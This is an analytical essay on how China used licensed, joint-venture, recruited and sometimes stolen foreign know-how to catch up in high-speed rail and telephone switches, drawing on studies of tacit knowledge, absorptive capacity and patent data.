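# China's catch-up in rail, telecoms and semiconductors: what acquired know-how did, and what it implies for AI

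## Ways of acquiring technology, and what counts as catching up

Since the 1970s, Chinese companies and government bodies have obtained foreign technology on a very large scale. They bought machines and took some apart, paid for licences, formed joint ventures with foreign manufacturers, hired engineers from abroad and, in some cases, stole trade secrets. Acquired know-how is technical knowledge obtained from another firm or country in any of these ways.

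Chinese firms reached or passed the foreign leaders in high-speed rail and telecom network equipment. Firms used much the same methods in advanced processor chips and the machines that print them, but still trail by years. Access to foreign know-how cannot explain that difference by itself, since both groups had it. The explanation also matters for AI, where Chinese models trail American ones by months.

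### What each channel carries

Know-how has several parts, which can be transferred separately. For a turbine blade in a jet engine, these include the design, which specifies its shape and alloy, and the procedure for casting it. A third part is the reasons behind both, such as why the cooling holes are where they are and which earlier versions cracked. An engineer without the reasons can copy the blade but cannot safely change it. A fourth part is skill, such as a foundry worker's ability to spot a bad casting before anyone tests it.

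Buying a product gives the buyer its performance but very little of the know-how behind it. According to Matt Brazil's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (2025), China's National University of Defense Technology built its Tianhe-1 supercomputer around 6,144 Intel processors and 5,120 AMD graphics chips. Its engineers could learn a lot from the project about linking processors together, but almost nothing about manufacturing them. To learn more, a buyer has to reverse engineer the product, which means studying it to work out how it was made. *International Technology Transfer* (Maskus and Saggi, 2014), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, gives the example of local firms learning from the design and engine of an imported car. Taking a product apart shows a buyer much about its dimensions, materials and layout, less about the procedures used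 to make it, and almost nothing about the reasons behind them. Smuggled products have the same limits, and they come without the supplier's service engineers.

A licence lets one firm use another's technology for a fee, and may also cover drawings, process specifications and training. The owner decides what to include. Maskus and Saggi explain that licences are awkward to negotiate because a buyer cannot judge what the information is worth before seeing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. According to one theory, multinational companies exist because firms open wholly owned subsidiaries abroad to avoid this problem.

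A joint venture transfers more know-how because it puts both firms' people in one business. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological Issues in Technology Transfer* reports the management scholar Bruce Kogut's argument that some knowledge moves only this way because it is embedded in an organisation. Making parts for a foreign firm can have a similar effect. When the American planemaker McDonnell sold airliners to China, Chinese negotiators demanded the technology and the right to build ever larger pieces of the aircraft. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, which draws on the journalist John Fialka, links this work on nose cones and fuselages to better-made fuselages on later Chinese fighters. The factories had learned to work aluminium, so they could make this improvement without stealing a fighter design.

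Governments can require foreign firms to form a joint venture before entering their market. The OECD paper *International Technology Transfer Policies* (Andrenelli, Gourdon and Moïsé, 2019) treats this exchange of market access for technology as a main sign that a transfer is forced. But Maskus and Saggi warn that a foreign firm pushed into a joint venture may hold back its key technologies or otherwise hamper its partner's learning.

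Hiring experienced engineers brings in both skill and an understanding of why a process works, because they remember the failed experiments as well as the final recipe. Chinese governments have recruited this way for decades. Project 111, which began in 2006, aimed to attract 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, and the Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008. But each recruit knows only part of a technology. A process engineer from a large factory may know one stage of production very well and hardly know the next.

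Espionage by hacking mostly yields files, while an insider who takes files may also understand them. ITIF reports that Xiaorong You, a principal engineer at Coca-Cola, took trade secrets about coatings for food packaging that had cost their owners about $120 million to develop. She then joined Eastman Chemical and photographed its laboratory equipment to show her Chinese business partner what industrial equipment they would need. The formulas alone were evidently not enough to start a factory. A jury convicted her in 2021.

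Theft may not transfer the most knowledge, though it attracts the most attention. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judge that the main practices behind China's AI-related technology transfers are not illegal.

### Why documents fall short

Codified knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as blueprints, source code and process recipes. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, and the best-known field study of it is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins.

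Collins followed the spread of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. It was cheap, at roughly £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already made the simplest version could make another in a few days. Articles about it were plentiful, but Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved people moving for a longer period. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

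Some of the obstacles were small physical details. Collins described one nearly fifty years later in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. A builder who had visited a working laboratory copied the clumsy metal frame that held the capacitor up, close to the electrode. Other written details were stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossible. An American group succeeded completely with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

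The study is limited evidence, because Collins offered it as an illustration and chose a new experimental field where the effect would be easy to see. It also combines two reasons why details went missing. Some scientists withheld them on purpose, and one told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. Other details were missing because the source laboratory didn't know they mattered. The lead length was one of these, and once somebody understands it, it can be explained in a sentence. Much tacit knowledge could likewise be written down but hasn't been yet. A later article on the laser even listed manufacturers' part numbers, though the first laboratory that tried to follow it still began by phoning the authors. The distinction matters to a thief or a licensee because internal documents will fill in what the owner concealed from the public, but cannot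 contain what the owner never noticed.

The delay can be long. Russian physicists measured a property of sapphire crystals called the quality factor about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated the result, in 1999. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder now than it was a century ago, despite globalisation and better communications. They support this with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. They are arguing against the older idea that latecomers can advance cheaply by using other people's research. Their argument probably applies less to civilian goods, because a firm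 that makes trains or telecoms switches can often buy the difficult parts from the original suppliers and invite their engineers to help, which a builder of stealth fighters can't do.

### Absorptive capacity

How much a firm gains from outside technology depends as much on its ability to learn as on how it acquires the technology. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) introduced its title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. The term is also used for countries. The paper argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. It cites an experiment in which students who had first learned the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than beginners did. Firms build the ability through their own research, manufacturing and training. Research therefore both produces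 new knowledge and makes other people's knowledge usable, and the second effect matters more when the outside knowledge is hard to learn.

According to Cohen and Levinthal, a firm can buy this ability by hiring only to a limited extent. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, especially in product and process development, because they have to learn the firm's own routines and needs. Their colleagues must also know enough to understand them, or even a brilliant recruit will change little.

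Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, apply similar reasoning to Chinese cyber espionage. They treat acquiring data, absorbing it and using it against competitors as separate steps, and argue that stolen data can lose value at each one. Chinese officials have complained about weak absorption too. Long Guoqiang, of a research centre under China's cabinet, wrote that the country stressed importing technology and neglected absorbing it. Matt Brazil records a popular joke about importing technology, falling behind, importing again and falling behind again.

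Cohen and Levinthal also describe a condition they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge new developments there, so it sees no reason to invest, and returning becomes more expensive every year. Late entry into an industry like chips may still be possible, because lockout depends on the firm's own estimate that catching up won't be profitable. A government prepared to carry losses for many years can finance an investment that a sensible firm would refuse, although money alone does not shorten the learning.

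### From prototype to leadership

A prototype shows that a technology can work, at any price and with its makers standing by. One of Collins's physicists described big lasers at this stage, saying that laboratories did not normally demonstrate them because they worked perhaps one day in five. A product has to work for a customer who did not build it. Volume production means making thousands of near-identical copies at a price buyers will pay, which requires dependable suppliers and a great deal of process control. A leader sets the frontier, the best performance anyone has reached in a technology at a given time. Acquired know-how can help with all the earlier stages, but a firm at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to learn from. Parity is slightly less demanding than leadership, but it still requires matching the frontier in performance, cost and volume at the same time.

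News reports usually give a gap in years, counted from when the leader first did what the follower can do now. This figure can mislead because the same lag means a larger difference in performance when the frontier is advancing faster. A four-year lag is a fourfold difference if performance at the frontier doubles every two years, but a sixteenfold difference if it doubles every year. A gap can also close on one measure and stay open on another. Tianhe-3, a successor to the supercomputer with the Intel processors, appears to use Chinese chips one or two generations behind the best, but Brazil rates it as competitive with the fastest American machines. A builder can make up for weaker chips by installing more of them and paying for the extra electricity.

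How widely a technology spreads within a country is a separate matter from how soon it arrives. In research that Maskus and Saggi review, the economists Comin and Hobijn tracked fifteen technologies between 1820 and 2003 and found that countries took up the newer ones faster. Comin and a co-author later found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely they used such technologies had nevertheless grown. Those results concern use rather than manufacture, but the gap between a country making its first chip of a given kind and making its millionth can be just as large.

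A chip starts as a design, a computer file that describes its transistors and their connections. Fabrication turns the design into hardware on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, through hundreds of steps. Many firms only design chips and pay a specialist to fabricate them. Lithography prints the circuit patterns on the wafer with light. Its two most advanced forms are immersion DUV, which uses deep ultraviolet light, and EUV, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, is newer and prints finer patterns. A process node is the label of a manufacturing generation, such as 7 nm. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $25 at a yield of 80 per cent and $100 at 20 per cent. Two factories at the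 same node can therefore have very different costs per working chip, and taking apart one good chip from each would not reveal the difference.

### Did acquisition cause the success?

When a firm licenses a foreign design and leads its industry fifteen years later, the licence may not be the cause. In the Chinese cases, state money usually also paid for research and factories, and protected demand at home gave local suppliers customers while their products were still inferior. The firm might have succeeded without the licence, only later, or the licence might have been worthless without the orders. Andrenelli and colleagues cite a study that attributes the rapid growth of foreign research centres in China from the 1990s to both the government's demands on foreign firms and its policies to build up local companies' capacity to learn. Both were in force at the same time, so we cannot tell from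 the growth in research centres what either would have done alone.

Selection makes the effect of acquired technology even harder to judge. Capable firms are better at recognising which technology is worth having, so they would tend to acquire more of it and also to succeed more often, even if the acquisition added little. Criminal cases are skewed in another way, because they include only detected thefts. An arrest also often comes before the thieves have had time to use the technology, so court records are better evidence of what they wanted than of what they could have made with it. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since a chipmaker that trails by years after hiring a rival's engineers might have trailed by a decade without them.

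Narrower comparisons are more useful than the overall record of an industry. One can compare the parts that a licence covered with the parts it left out, or a firm's last product before a group of engineers arrived with its first one afterwards. The most useful cases are those missing part of the usual combination of foreign know-how, money and protected customers. In some, firms had plenty of foreign know-how but no protected customers. In others, they had money and customers, but a foreign supplier refused to sell.

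## High-speed rail: trains licensed from four foreign makers

China's high-speed rail industry had foreign know-how, state money and protected customers at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Some narrower comparisons are possible because Chinese engineers had built fast trains before they had any licences, and the licences left out parts of the technology.

China opened its first high-speed line, between Beijing and Tianjin, in 2008. By the end of 2025 it had 50,400 km of high-speed line, about 70 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026).

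### Chinese trains before 2004

In the 1980s Chinese passenger trains averaged 48 km/h. The Ministry of Railways could not afford high-speed lines, so it began by speeding up old ones, according to *Philosophical Reflection on Innovation and Development of China's High-speed Railway* (Fu Zhihuan, 2021). Fu was railways minister until 2003 and has a stake in how people remember the period. The ministry's first trial raised the top speed between Guangzhou and Shenzhen from 100 to 160 km/h, and from 1997 it raised train speeds across the country in six rounds. A planned line from Beijing to Shanghai stalled for five years while officials argued over whether to use magnetic levitation. The ministry objected that a foreign company controlled the technology and that levitating trains could not run on the rest of the network.

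Meanwhile China built a 405 km line between Qinhuangdao and Shenyang, including a 66 km stretch for tests at 300 km/h. A Chinese train called China Star reached 321.5 km/h in tests in November 2002. Its designers intended it to run at 270 km/h, but its axles overheated in trial running and the railway restricted its speed, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026).

Another domestic train, the Blue Arrow, was further along. Eight of them had carried passengers between Guangzhou and Shenzhen for years, and the ministry had ordered four more for a line in the north-east. In 2003 the ministry cancelled that order without explanation, leaving parts worth tens of millions of yuan in warehouses. This account comes from Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?* (2011), a translated report from the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekend. Jin Luzhong, a former science official, formally complained in 2006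 that the ministry was blocking Chinese designs that were almost ready for commercial use.

Liu Zhijun, the minister who made this change, took office in 2003 and wanted fast trains on several main routes as soon as possible. Zhang Shuguang, one of his senior officials, said that China might otherwise have needed more than a decade to catch up. Nobody had a better estimate, but his is weak evidence because he was defending the purchase.

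### One buyer and several sellers

On 17 June 2004 the ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) sets out the terms. A foreign firm had to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before it could bid. It also had to offer a competitive price and put a Chinese brand on the finished train. It had to pass on later improvements as well as the existing design, and the Chinese partner had to become able to manage without it.

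The ministry could demand this because it was the only Chinese customer, and foreign firms were competing for its orders. Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train and a further €390 million for the technology, and left as many as 50 items in the tender unanswered. The ministry dropped it from the round. Siemens came back in 2005, cut its prices, agreed to a comprehensive transfer and won an order for 60 trains. Kawasaki sold its 60 trains for 9.3 billion yuan, or 155 million each. Its technology cost China about 0.6 billion yuan, roughly $100 million, according to *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016). Siemens had first asked for more than twice as much per train, though its train was faster, so the prices are not strictly comparable.

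Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology, and Kawasaki went ahead over the objections of other Japanese companies. The ministry kept Kawasaki in the contest despite an online boycott campaign in China, because excluding the Japanese would have weakened competition among the bidders. Xinmin Weekly describes China Star as a bargaining chip in these negotiations, and the railway did not finally retire it until the purchases ended in 2006.

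Barrett gives the sellers' first orders as follows.

| Seller | Foreign design | Chinese manufacturer | Trains ordered | Chinese name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alstom (France) | New Pendolino | Changchun Railway Vehicles | 60 | CRH5 |
| Bombardier (Canada) | Regina | Joint venture with Sifang, Qingdao | 40 | CRH1A |
| Kawasaki (Japan) | E2 Shinkansen | Sifang, Qingdao | 60 | CRH2A |
| Siemens (Germany) | ICE3 | Tangshan Railway Vehicle | 60 | CRH3C |

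The Chinese manufacturers belonged to two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR, which the government later merged into a single company, CRRC.

### What the contracts conveyed

A typical contract had four parts, according to Lin and colleagues, who drew on ministry reports and interviews with engineers. The two sides adapted a foreign train to Chinese conditions, which the contracts called joint design, and the seller provided blueprints, gave instructions for each manufacturing procedure and trained the Chinese engineers. Production of Kawasaki's order moved to China in stages. Kawasaki delivered three finished trains from Japan and supplied six more for Chinese workers to assemble, and Sifang then built the other 51 itself.

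The sellers withheld the design principles and the data behind them. Chinese engineers learned, in the same paper's words, "the how but not the why of building trains". They could copy the trains but not safely redesign them for higher speeds.

Fu gives a longer list of what the foreign firms refused to transfer. It includes key hardware and software for the bogies (the wheeled frames under each carriage), the air brakes, the onboard control network and the converters that feed current to the motors. He writes that Chinese railways for some time needed foreign technical support just to adjust important settings on their own trains.

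His account seems inconsistent with an entry in the official railway yearbook, reproduced by Lin and colleagues, which records that a CNR factory in Dalian received technology from Toshiba for converters, motors, control networks and bogies. Both may be accurate, since a factory can receive the drawings for a converter without the software or the calculations. The sellers also differed, by their own accounts, in how much technology they transferred. Bombardier's president in China boasted that it transferred whatever the Chinese market needed. Alstom's chief executive, Patrick Kron, said his company had been careful to keep its key technology and accused Siemens of letting its own leak out.

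### From assembly to redesign

The first imported designs were for up to about 250 km/h, but the ministry wanted 350. In February 2008 it agreed a joint programme with the science ministry, which contributed nearly 10 billion yuan. The programme involved 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres. Its researchers had to work out for themselves much of what the sellers had withheld. CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki the same year and began building its own variants of the Japanese train.

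The main results were the CRH380A and CRH380B, which Chinese factories developed from the imported trains. A version of the CRH380A reached 486.1 km/h in a test in December 2010. Liu was in the cab and is said to have ordered the driver to hold the maximum speed while a foreign engineer pleaded with them to slow down.

On 23 July 2011 two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing at least 40 people. Dialogue Earth reported that signalling experts were astonished because the line and the trains used mature European technology that should have prevented a collision even if the drivers had fallen asleep. A State Council inquiry later blamed a design flaw in Chinese signalling equipment and poor safety management. China had been opening lines faster than its engineers and managers learned how the whole system behaved when one part failed, and better drawings of the trains would not have helped. Fu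 writes that the ministry afterwards stopped rushing to meet construction deadlines and put more effort into developing train control in China.

Buying from four makers had also left the railway with four incompatible families of trains. Their couplers were at different heights and their electrical controls differed, so one type could hardly be joined to another. They needed different spare wheels, and their seating layouts varied so much that one type could not easily replace another. The Fuxing, a standard Chinese train for 350 km/h, was meant to end this incompatibility. Its designers started from China's own requirements instead of modifying a foreign train. The railway set aside 90 km of a line under construction, between Yuanping and Taiyuan, to test it.

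*CR-Fuxing high-speed EMU series* (Lu, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) reports that Fuxing trains from different factories can run coupled together, and that 84 per cent of the train's 254 main technical standards are Chinese. Its traction converters handle 0.82 kilovolt-amperes per kilogram, against 0.43 in the CRH380A and 0.63 in the CRH380B. Lu, Zhang and Zhao all belong to Chinese state engineering bodies, and their tone is promotional. Even so, the railway had 1,191 standard sets in use by the end of 2022, far more than a demonstration would need.

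The next train, the CR450, is designed to run at 400 km/h in service. The railway unveiled two prototypes in December 2024. Caixin's *China Takes World's Fastest Train One Step Closer to Market* (2026) reported in August 2026 that they had finished 600,000 km of operational trials. On 5 December the operator announced that the design was final. The train is not yet in commercial service. It still needs a type certificate and a manufacturing licence before mass production can start, according to People's Daily's *CR450 Completes Design Finalisation* (2026).

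One prototype reached 453 km/h. The newspaper also reports that engineers cut the train's running resistance by 22 per cent, and that it uses about as much energy at 400 km/h as its predecessor does at 350. These figures are consistent, because air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed. Going from 350 to 400 km/h raises it by about 31 per cent, which a 22 per cent cut almost exactly cancels.

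China will run the world's fastest scheduled trains if the CR450 enters service as planned. Most high-speed services elsewhere run at 300 to 350 km/h, and Japan's experimental ALFA-X is designed for 360, according to Railway News' *China CR450 Completes 453 km/h Tests for 400 km/h 2026 Design*. China caught up with other countries some time ago. In 2025 it had 3,149 standard sets designed for 300 to 350 km/h, and by 2013 its manufacturers were already undercutting Japanese export offers by about half.

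### Evidence from patents

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much the transfers stimulated Chinese innovation. They counted Chinese patents by city, year and technology class, starting in 1996, and compared them in three ways at once. They compared cities that had a CSR or CNR subsidiary with cities that had none, technologies in the transfer contracts with other technologies, and the years before 2004 with the years after. The basic calculation is:

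Effect = (ΔRT − ΔRO) − (ΔNT − ΔNO)

Here Δ is the change in the logarithm of patents after 2004, R is the rail cities, N is other cities, T is the transferred technologies and O is other technologies. If a rail city was booming, its patents in unrelated fields would have risen too, and the first subtraction removes that growth. If the whole country was patenting more railway equipment, the second bracket removes that increase.

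The working paper puts the remaining increase at 42 per cent. (The estimate is 0.423 on a logarithmic scale, which strictly converts to about 53 per cent.) Excluding patents from CSR and CNR firms and from the ministry's 1,172 certified suppliers lowers it to 20 per cent. Nearly all of that drop comes from excluding CSR and CNR rather than the suppliers, so knowledge does not seem to have spread mainly down the supply chain. As a check, the economists repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen technologies, and only three runs gave a significant increase.

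Universities seem to have been important in spreading the knowledge. Outside the rail groups and their suppliers, patenting rose almost only in cities where universities had already patented in related fields. This is what one would expect if absorbing the technology depended on existing expertise, and the ministry had brought universities in to study the imported trains. Cities with such universities may also have had strong research firms, but using the universities' share of a city's patents instead gave largely the same result.

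The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), covers more than patents. It finds that productivity and revenue also grew faster at nearby firms that had not received the technology themselves. These gains depended more on how similar a firm's technology was to the transferred technology than on whether the firm bought from or sold to the recipients.

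Patent counts are a crude measure because a better door catch counts as much as a new bogie. The increase was 38 per cent for utility models, a Chinese type of patent for changes to a product's shape or structure, and 27 per cent for full invention patents, so much of the extra activity was modest adaptation.

I would worry more about what else happened after 2004.

The same factories received very large train orders, and from 2008 the research programme paid for work on the same technologies. The main estimate also counts every city with a CSR or CNR subsidiary as a recipient, even if the yearbooks record no contract there. So the 42 per cent probably reflects the transfers, the orders and the research money together. The 20 per cent is better evidence that knowledge spread, because it leaves out the firms that filled the orders. However, some of the research money went to universities and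 may have raised that figure too.

### The dispute over causes

Kawasaki says China caught up by copying its train. When CSR began patenting similar technology and offering trains for export, Kawasaki objected that the licence had allowed China to use Kawasaki's blueprints and expertise only at home. *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) quotes Harada Takuma, who had worked on the project: "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe." Kawasaki planned to sue for patent infringement but backed down. The ministry replied that Chinese engineers had digested and improved the foreign designs, and its spokesman called the Chinese trains far superior to the Shinkansen.

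No court ruled on the licence. A ruling for Kawasaki would have established that CSR broke the agreement, but not how much of the later trains' technology came from it. An Alstom executive said in 2010 that about 90 per cent of the technology in use came from partnerships or foreign equipment. He worked for a competitor, and he was speaking before the CRH380 entered service. Most of the fleet was licensed at the time, so a high share would be unsurprising.

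*Heading Off Track*, by the American think tank ITIF, puts more weight on state power. It argues that China forced foreign firms to hand over technology in return for contracts, in breach of World Trade Organization rules, and then subsidised its own manufacturers and steered orders to them. CRRC ended up with about 95 per cent of the domestic high-speed market. According to a European industry study it cites, the share of the Chinese rail market open to foreign suppliers fell from 63 per cent in 2009–2011 to 17 per cent in 2017–2019. The paper also considers CRRC less innovative than its foreign rivals, and argues that the revenue those rivals lost to CRRC would have paid for better research.

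This explains well how Chinese factories got the designs and enough orders to practise on, but it explains less well how they later redesigned the trains without the data the sellers had kept back. The Peking University scholar Lu Feng argues that China's existing engineering base and its testing made the redesign possible. Fu takes a similar view and supplies much of the detail. Chinese factories had developed at least 20 models of electric and diesel locomotive since the 1950s and built thousands of them. Beijing had a circular test track from 1958. In 1992 Southwest Jiaotong University completed a roller stand for testing whole vehicles at high speed, and foreign companies came to use it.

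Fu also compares trains with cars. China imported designs for both, but Fu thinks it did not get the same result with cars. He attributes the difference to the strength of the rail industry, which used the imports to develop its own products. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of engineering skill, because the railway was a single customer that could insist on Chinese designs, while carmakers sell to millions of separate buyers.

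China Star is the best evidence that both domestic skill and foreign technology mattered. Its engineers plainly knew a great deal, since they could build a 321 km/h train without a licence, and this must have helped them understand the foreign drawings. But they had not made the train reliable, and within a few years Chinese factories were producing dependable trains from those drawings. Fu himself credits the imports with better design methods, manufacturing processes and quality control, but he credits China's own decades of construction for the track, bridges and tunnels, which posed problems of climate and geology that no foreign package covered.

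The licences probably saved China years in making reliable trains in volume, but much less time in building the railway itself. Nobody can say how many years, because the ministry shelved the domestic trains, which were the only direct comparison.

### Foreign parts in Chinese trains

Liu announced in 2007 that Chinese factories made 70 per cent of the components in the new trains. Foreign firms supplied many components through joint ventures in China, so a brake or motor could count towards the 70 per cent and still depend on a foreign owner's drawings and software.

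China relied on foreign suppliers longest for the systems they had guarded most closely. In 2021 Fu wrote that China still bought much of its design software abroad and imported a few key products and devices. Two years later Lu and colleagues claimed that domestic companies provided all the key technologies for the Fuxing, including its brakes and control network. They added that its engineers had written the core traction control algorithms on their own programming platform.

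Braking appears to be largely solved for the CR450. The chief engineer of a China Academy of Railway Sciences company that worked on the brakes told People's Daily that in every emergency stop, the prototypes met the target of halting from 400 km/h within 6,500 metres. Railway News lists bogies, pantographs (the arms that collect current from the overhead wire) and high-voltage cables among the parts developed in China.

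The origin of the bearings is harder to judge. A Chinese-designed bogie can run on imported axle bearings, and public descriptions of the Fuxing and the CR450 tend to cover the large systems but not who made the bearings or the power chips inside the converters. There seems to be no independent count of foreign parts in the trains of 2025 or 2026. Imported parts probably make up a small share of a train's value, but a train cannot run without bearings, so even a cheap imported part could give a foreign supplier or its government a good deal of leverage.

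## Telephone switches: from a joint venture to Chinese designs

Telephone switches, unlike trains, allow a direct comparison between foreign and Chinese designs. Through the 1990s, joint ventures making foreign designs competed with Chinese firms selling their own, and some of those Chinese firms had much closer ties to foreign manufacturers than others.

They were competing for a very large market. China had 0.3 telephones per 100 people in 1980 and 25.9 in 2001, according to Tan's *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization* (2003).

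### How a digital switch works

A telephone switch, also called an exchange, connects one line to another during a call. It detects when someone lifts a handset, reads the number dialled, finds a free path, rings the other telephone and records the call for billing. In older crossbar exchanges, electromagnets closed metal contacts to make the path. Software controls a digital switch, which turns each caller's voice into 8,000 numbers a second. The switch sends the numbers from many calls over the same wires by giving each caller a separate time slot. It connects two callers by moving the numbers from each caller's slot into the other's.

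*Switching systems and switching software development in China* (Chen, Yan and Li, 1993) describes two Chinese designs, the DS-30 and the HJD-04, each for 30,000 lines. The DS-30 could handle 300,000 attempted calls in its busiest hour, or about 83 a second. Its designers divided the work among many processors, so none had to be especially fast.

By about 1990, this had made building a switch realistic for a small team. The team could buy standard chips abroad instead of making them. Much of the difficulty lay in the software, which had to keep thousands of calls separate and recover from a failed circuit board without cutting people off. Writing it took skilled programmers and a lot of testing, but no expensive factory. *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry* (Smith-Gillespie, 2001) calls communications equipment "configurational", meaning that a manufacturer can combine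 components and subsystems from different suppliers into its own product. The thesis applies this mainly to later internet and optical equipment, but the idea fits the switches well.

### Imports and Shanghai Bell

In 1978 China relied on crossbar exchanges and even older machines, and in some places operators still connected calls by hand. China Economic Review dates the country's first modern digital exchange, a Fujitsu machine in Fujian province, to 1980. Other foreign makers followed, and by 1996 seven of them, from six countries, each had more than 3 million lines installed in China.

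The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications wanted factories as well as exchanges. In 1983 it agreed to form Shanghai Bell with Bell Telephone Manufacturing, a Belgian company that then belonged to the American group ITT and later to Alcatel of France. The ministry's industrial arm, PTIC, took 60 per cent, the Belgian company 32 per cent and the Belgian government 8 per cent, according to Emiroğlu's *Catch-up with Generative State*.

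The venture made ITT's System 12, a modern design that also divided control among many processors. Shen's *System-12* (1999) describes the deal as a wholesale transfer of the technology. Bell also helped set up a second venture, Shanghai Belling, to make the switch's integrated circuits in China. Smith-Gillespie reports that by 1998 the localisation rate was 74 per cent for components and 90 per cent for software development, and that Shanghai Bell had made 33 million lines, about a quarter of all those sold in China.

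Siemens, NEC, Ericsson, Lucent, Nortel and Fujitsu later formed joint ventures too. From 1987 the government became more selective about partners and tried to admit only advanced technology. Tan notes that foreign firms were still more willing to transfer older products, whose profits were already shrinking, than the products they expected to profit from next.

### The HJD-04

One of the ministry's research institutes had produced a digital switch, the DS-2000, by 1986, but it failed commercially. PTIC then turned to an army engineering institute in Zhengzhou and a ministry factory in Luoyang that made crossbar exchanges. The three began working together in 1988 and had a new switch, the HJD-04, by 1991. The ministry approved it for the public network in September 1993.

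The army team had already worked with Fujitsu's F-150, and Emiroğlu says the HJD-04 combined the strengths of the F-150 and System 12 with newer technology. *Technology transfer and the acquisition of technological capabilities*, a thesis on both projects, contrasts the wholesale transfer at Shanghai Bell with the HJD-04, whose designers imported selected components and combined them with local expertise.

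Sources disagree about whether Shanghai Bell belonged to the project's research consortium. Emiroğlu includes it, while Smith-Gillespie and Shen (1999), in *HJD-04*, name only the other three organisations. As a member, Shanghai Bell could have explained System 12 to the designers directly. Otherwise, the knowledge had to come through PTIC, which was a partner in both projects, or through individual engineers.

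The HJD-04 sold for nearly half the price of comparable joint-venture switches. *Flying dragon heralds auspicious climate* (Wang and Sun, 1995) reports that the state had set aside 500 million yuan to improve the switch's quality and expand production. In 1995 the government merged nine manufacturers of the switch and some research institutes into a company called Great Dragon.

### Huawei and ZTE

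ZTE began in 1985 as Zhongxing Semiconductor. One of its three sponsors was a factory under the aerospace ministry. It won a licence for a small digital switch, the ZX500, in 1990, and its larger ZXJ10 followed in 1995.

Ren Zhengfei, a former army officer, founded Huawei as a private company in 1988. *A New Direction for China's Defense Industry* (Medeiros, Cliff and colleagues, 2005) says that Huawei reverse engineered some Lucent products in its early years and then spent heavily on its own research. Huawei obtained a network licence for a small version of its C&C08 switch in 1994 and a large one in 1995. Datang, which grew out of the ministry's research system, also got a switch licence in 1995.

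Tan's figures show how the market for central office switches, the exchanges in the public network, changed hands.

| Share of market | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imports | 100% | 89% | 54% | 5% | 0% |
| Joint ventures | 0% | 11% | 36% | 63% | 57% |
| Chinese suppliers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 32% | 43% |

Emiroğlu also repeats a claim that national firms made 98 per cent of newly added switches, which can only be true if joint ventures count as national firms.

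According to figures from the market researcher Pyramid Research, which Smith-Gillespie reproduces, Huawei, ZTE, Datang and Great Dragon together shipped 21 per cent of new lines in 1996 and 41 per cent in 1998. Huawei's share rose from 8 to 18 per cent, putting it second to Alcatel, whose share fell from 35 to 22 per cent. The Chinese firms still accounted for only about 18 per cent of all installed lines, because exchanges stay in service for many years.

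### How the knowledge spread

The main study of this spread is Mu and Lee's *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* (2005). According to Emiroğlu, their explanation has three parts: the policy of trading market access for technology, the spread of knowledge from Shanghai Bell to the HJD-04 consortium and to Huawei, and the government's promotion of the industry.

People carried much of this knowledge. Ministries sent engineers from other parts of the industry to train or work temporarily at joint ventures, and Shanghai Bell accepted them partly in return for favours from the telecoms ministry. Many of these engineers later moved to Chinese companies for higher pay and harder problems. Shanghai Bell also worked with local universities and research institutes to adapt System 12 to Chinese conditions. According to Shan and Jolly, cited by Emiroğlu, this collaboration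 spread skills that later helped the HJD-04 succeed.

More than eighty electronics firms grew up around Shanghai Bell, according to Smith-Gillespie, so Chinese designers probably had more local suppliers than they would have had in 1985. Engineers who installed and maintained imported exchanges could also learn how a switch behaved under heavy traffic and which parts failed.

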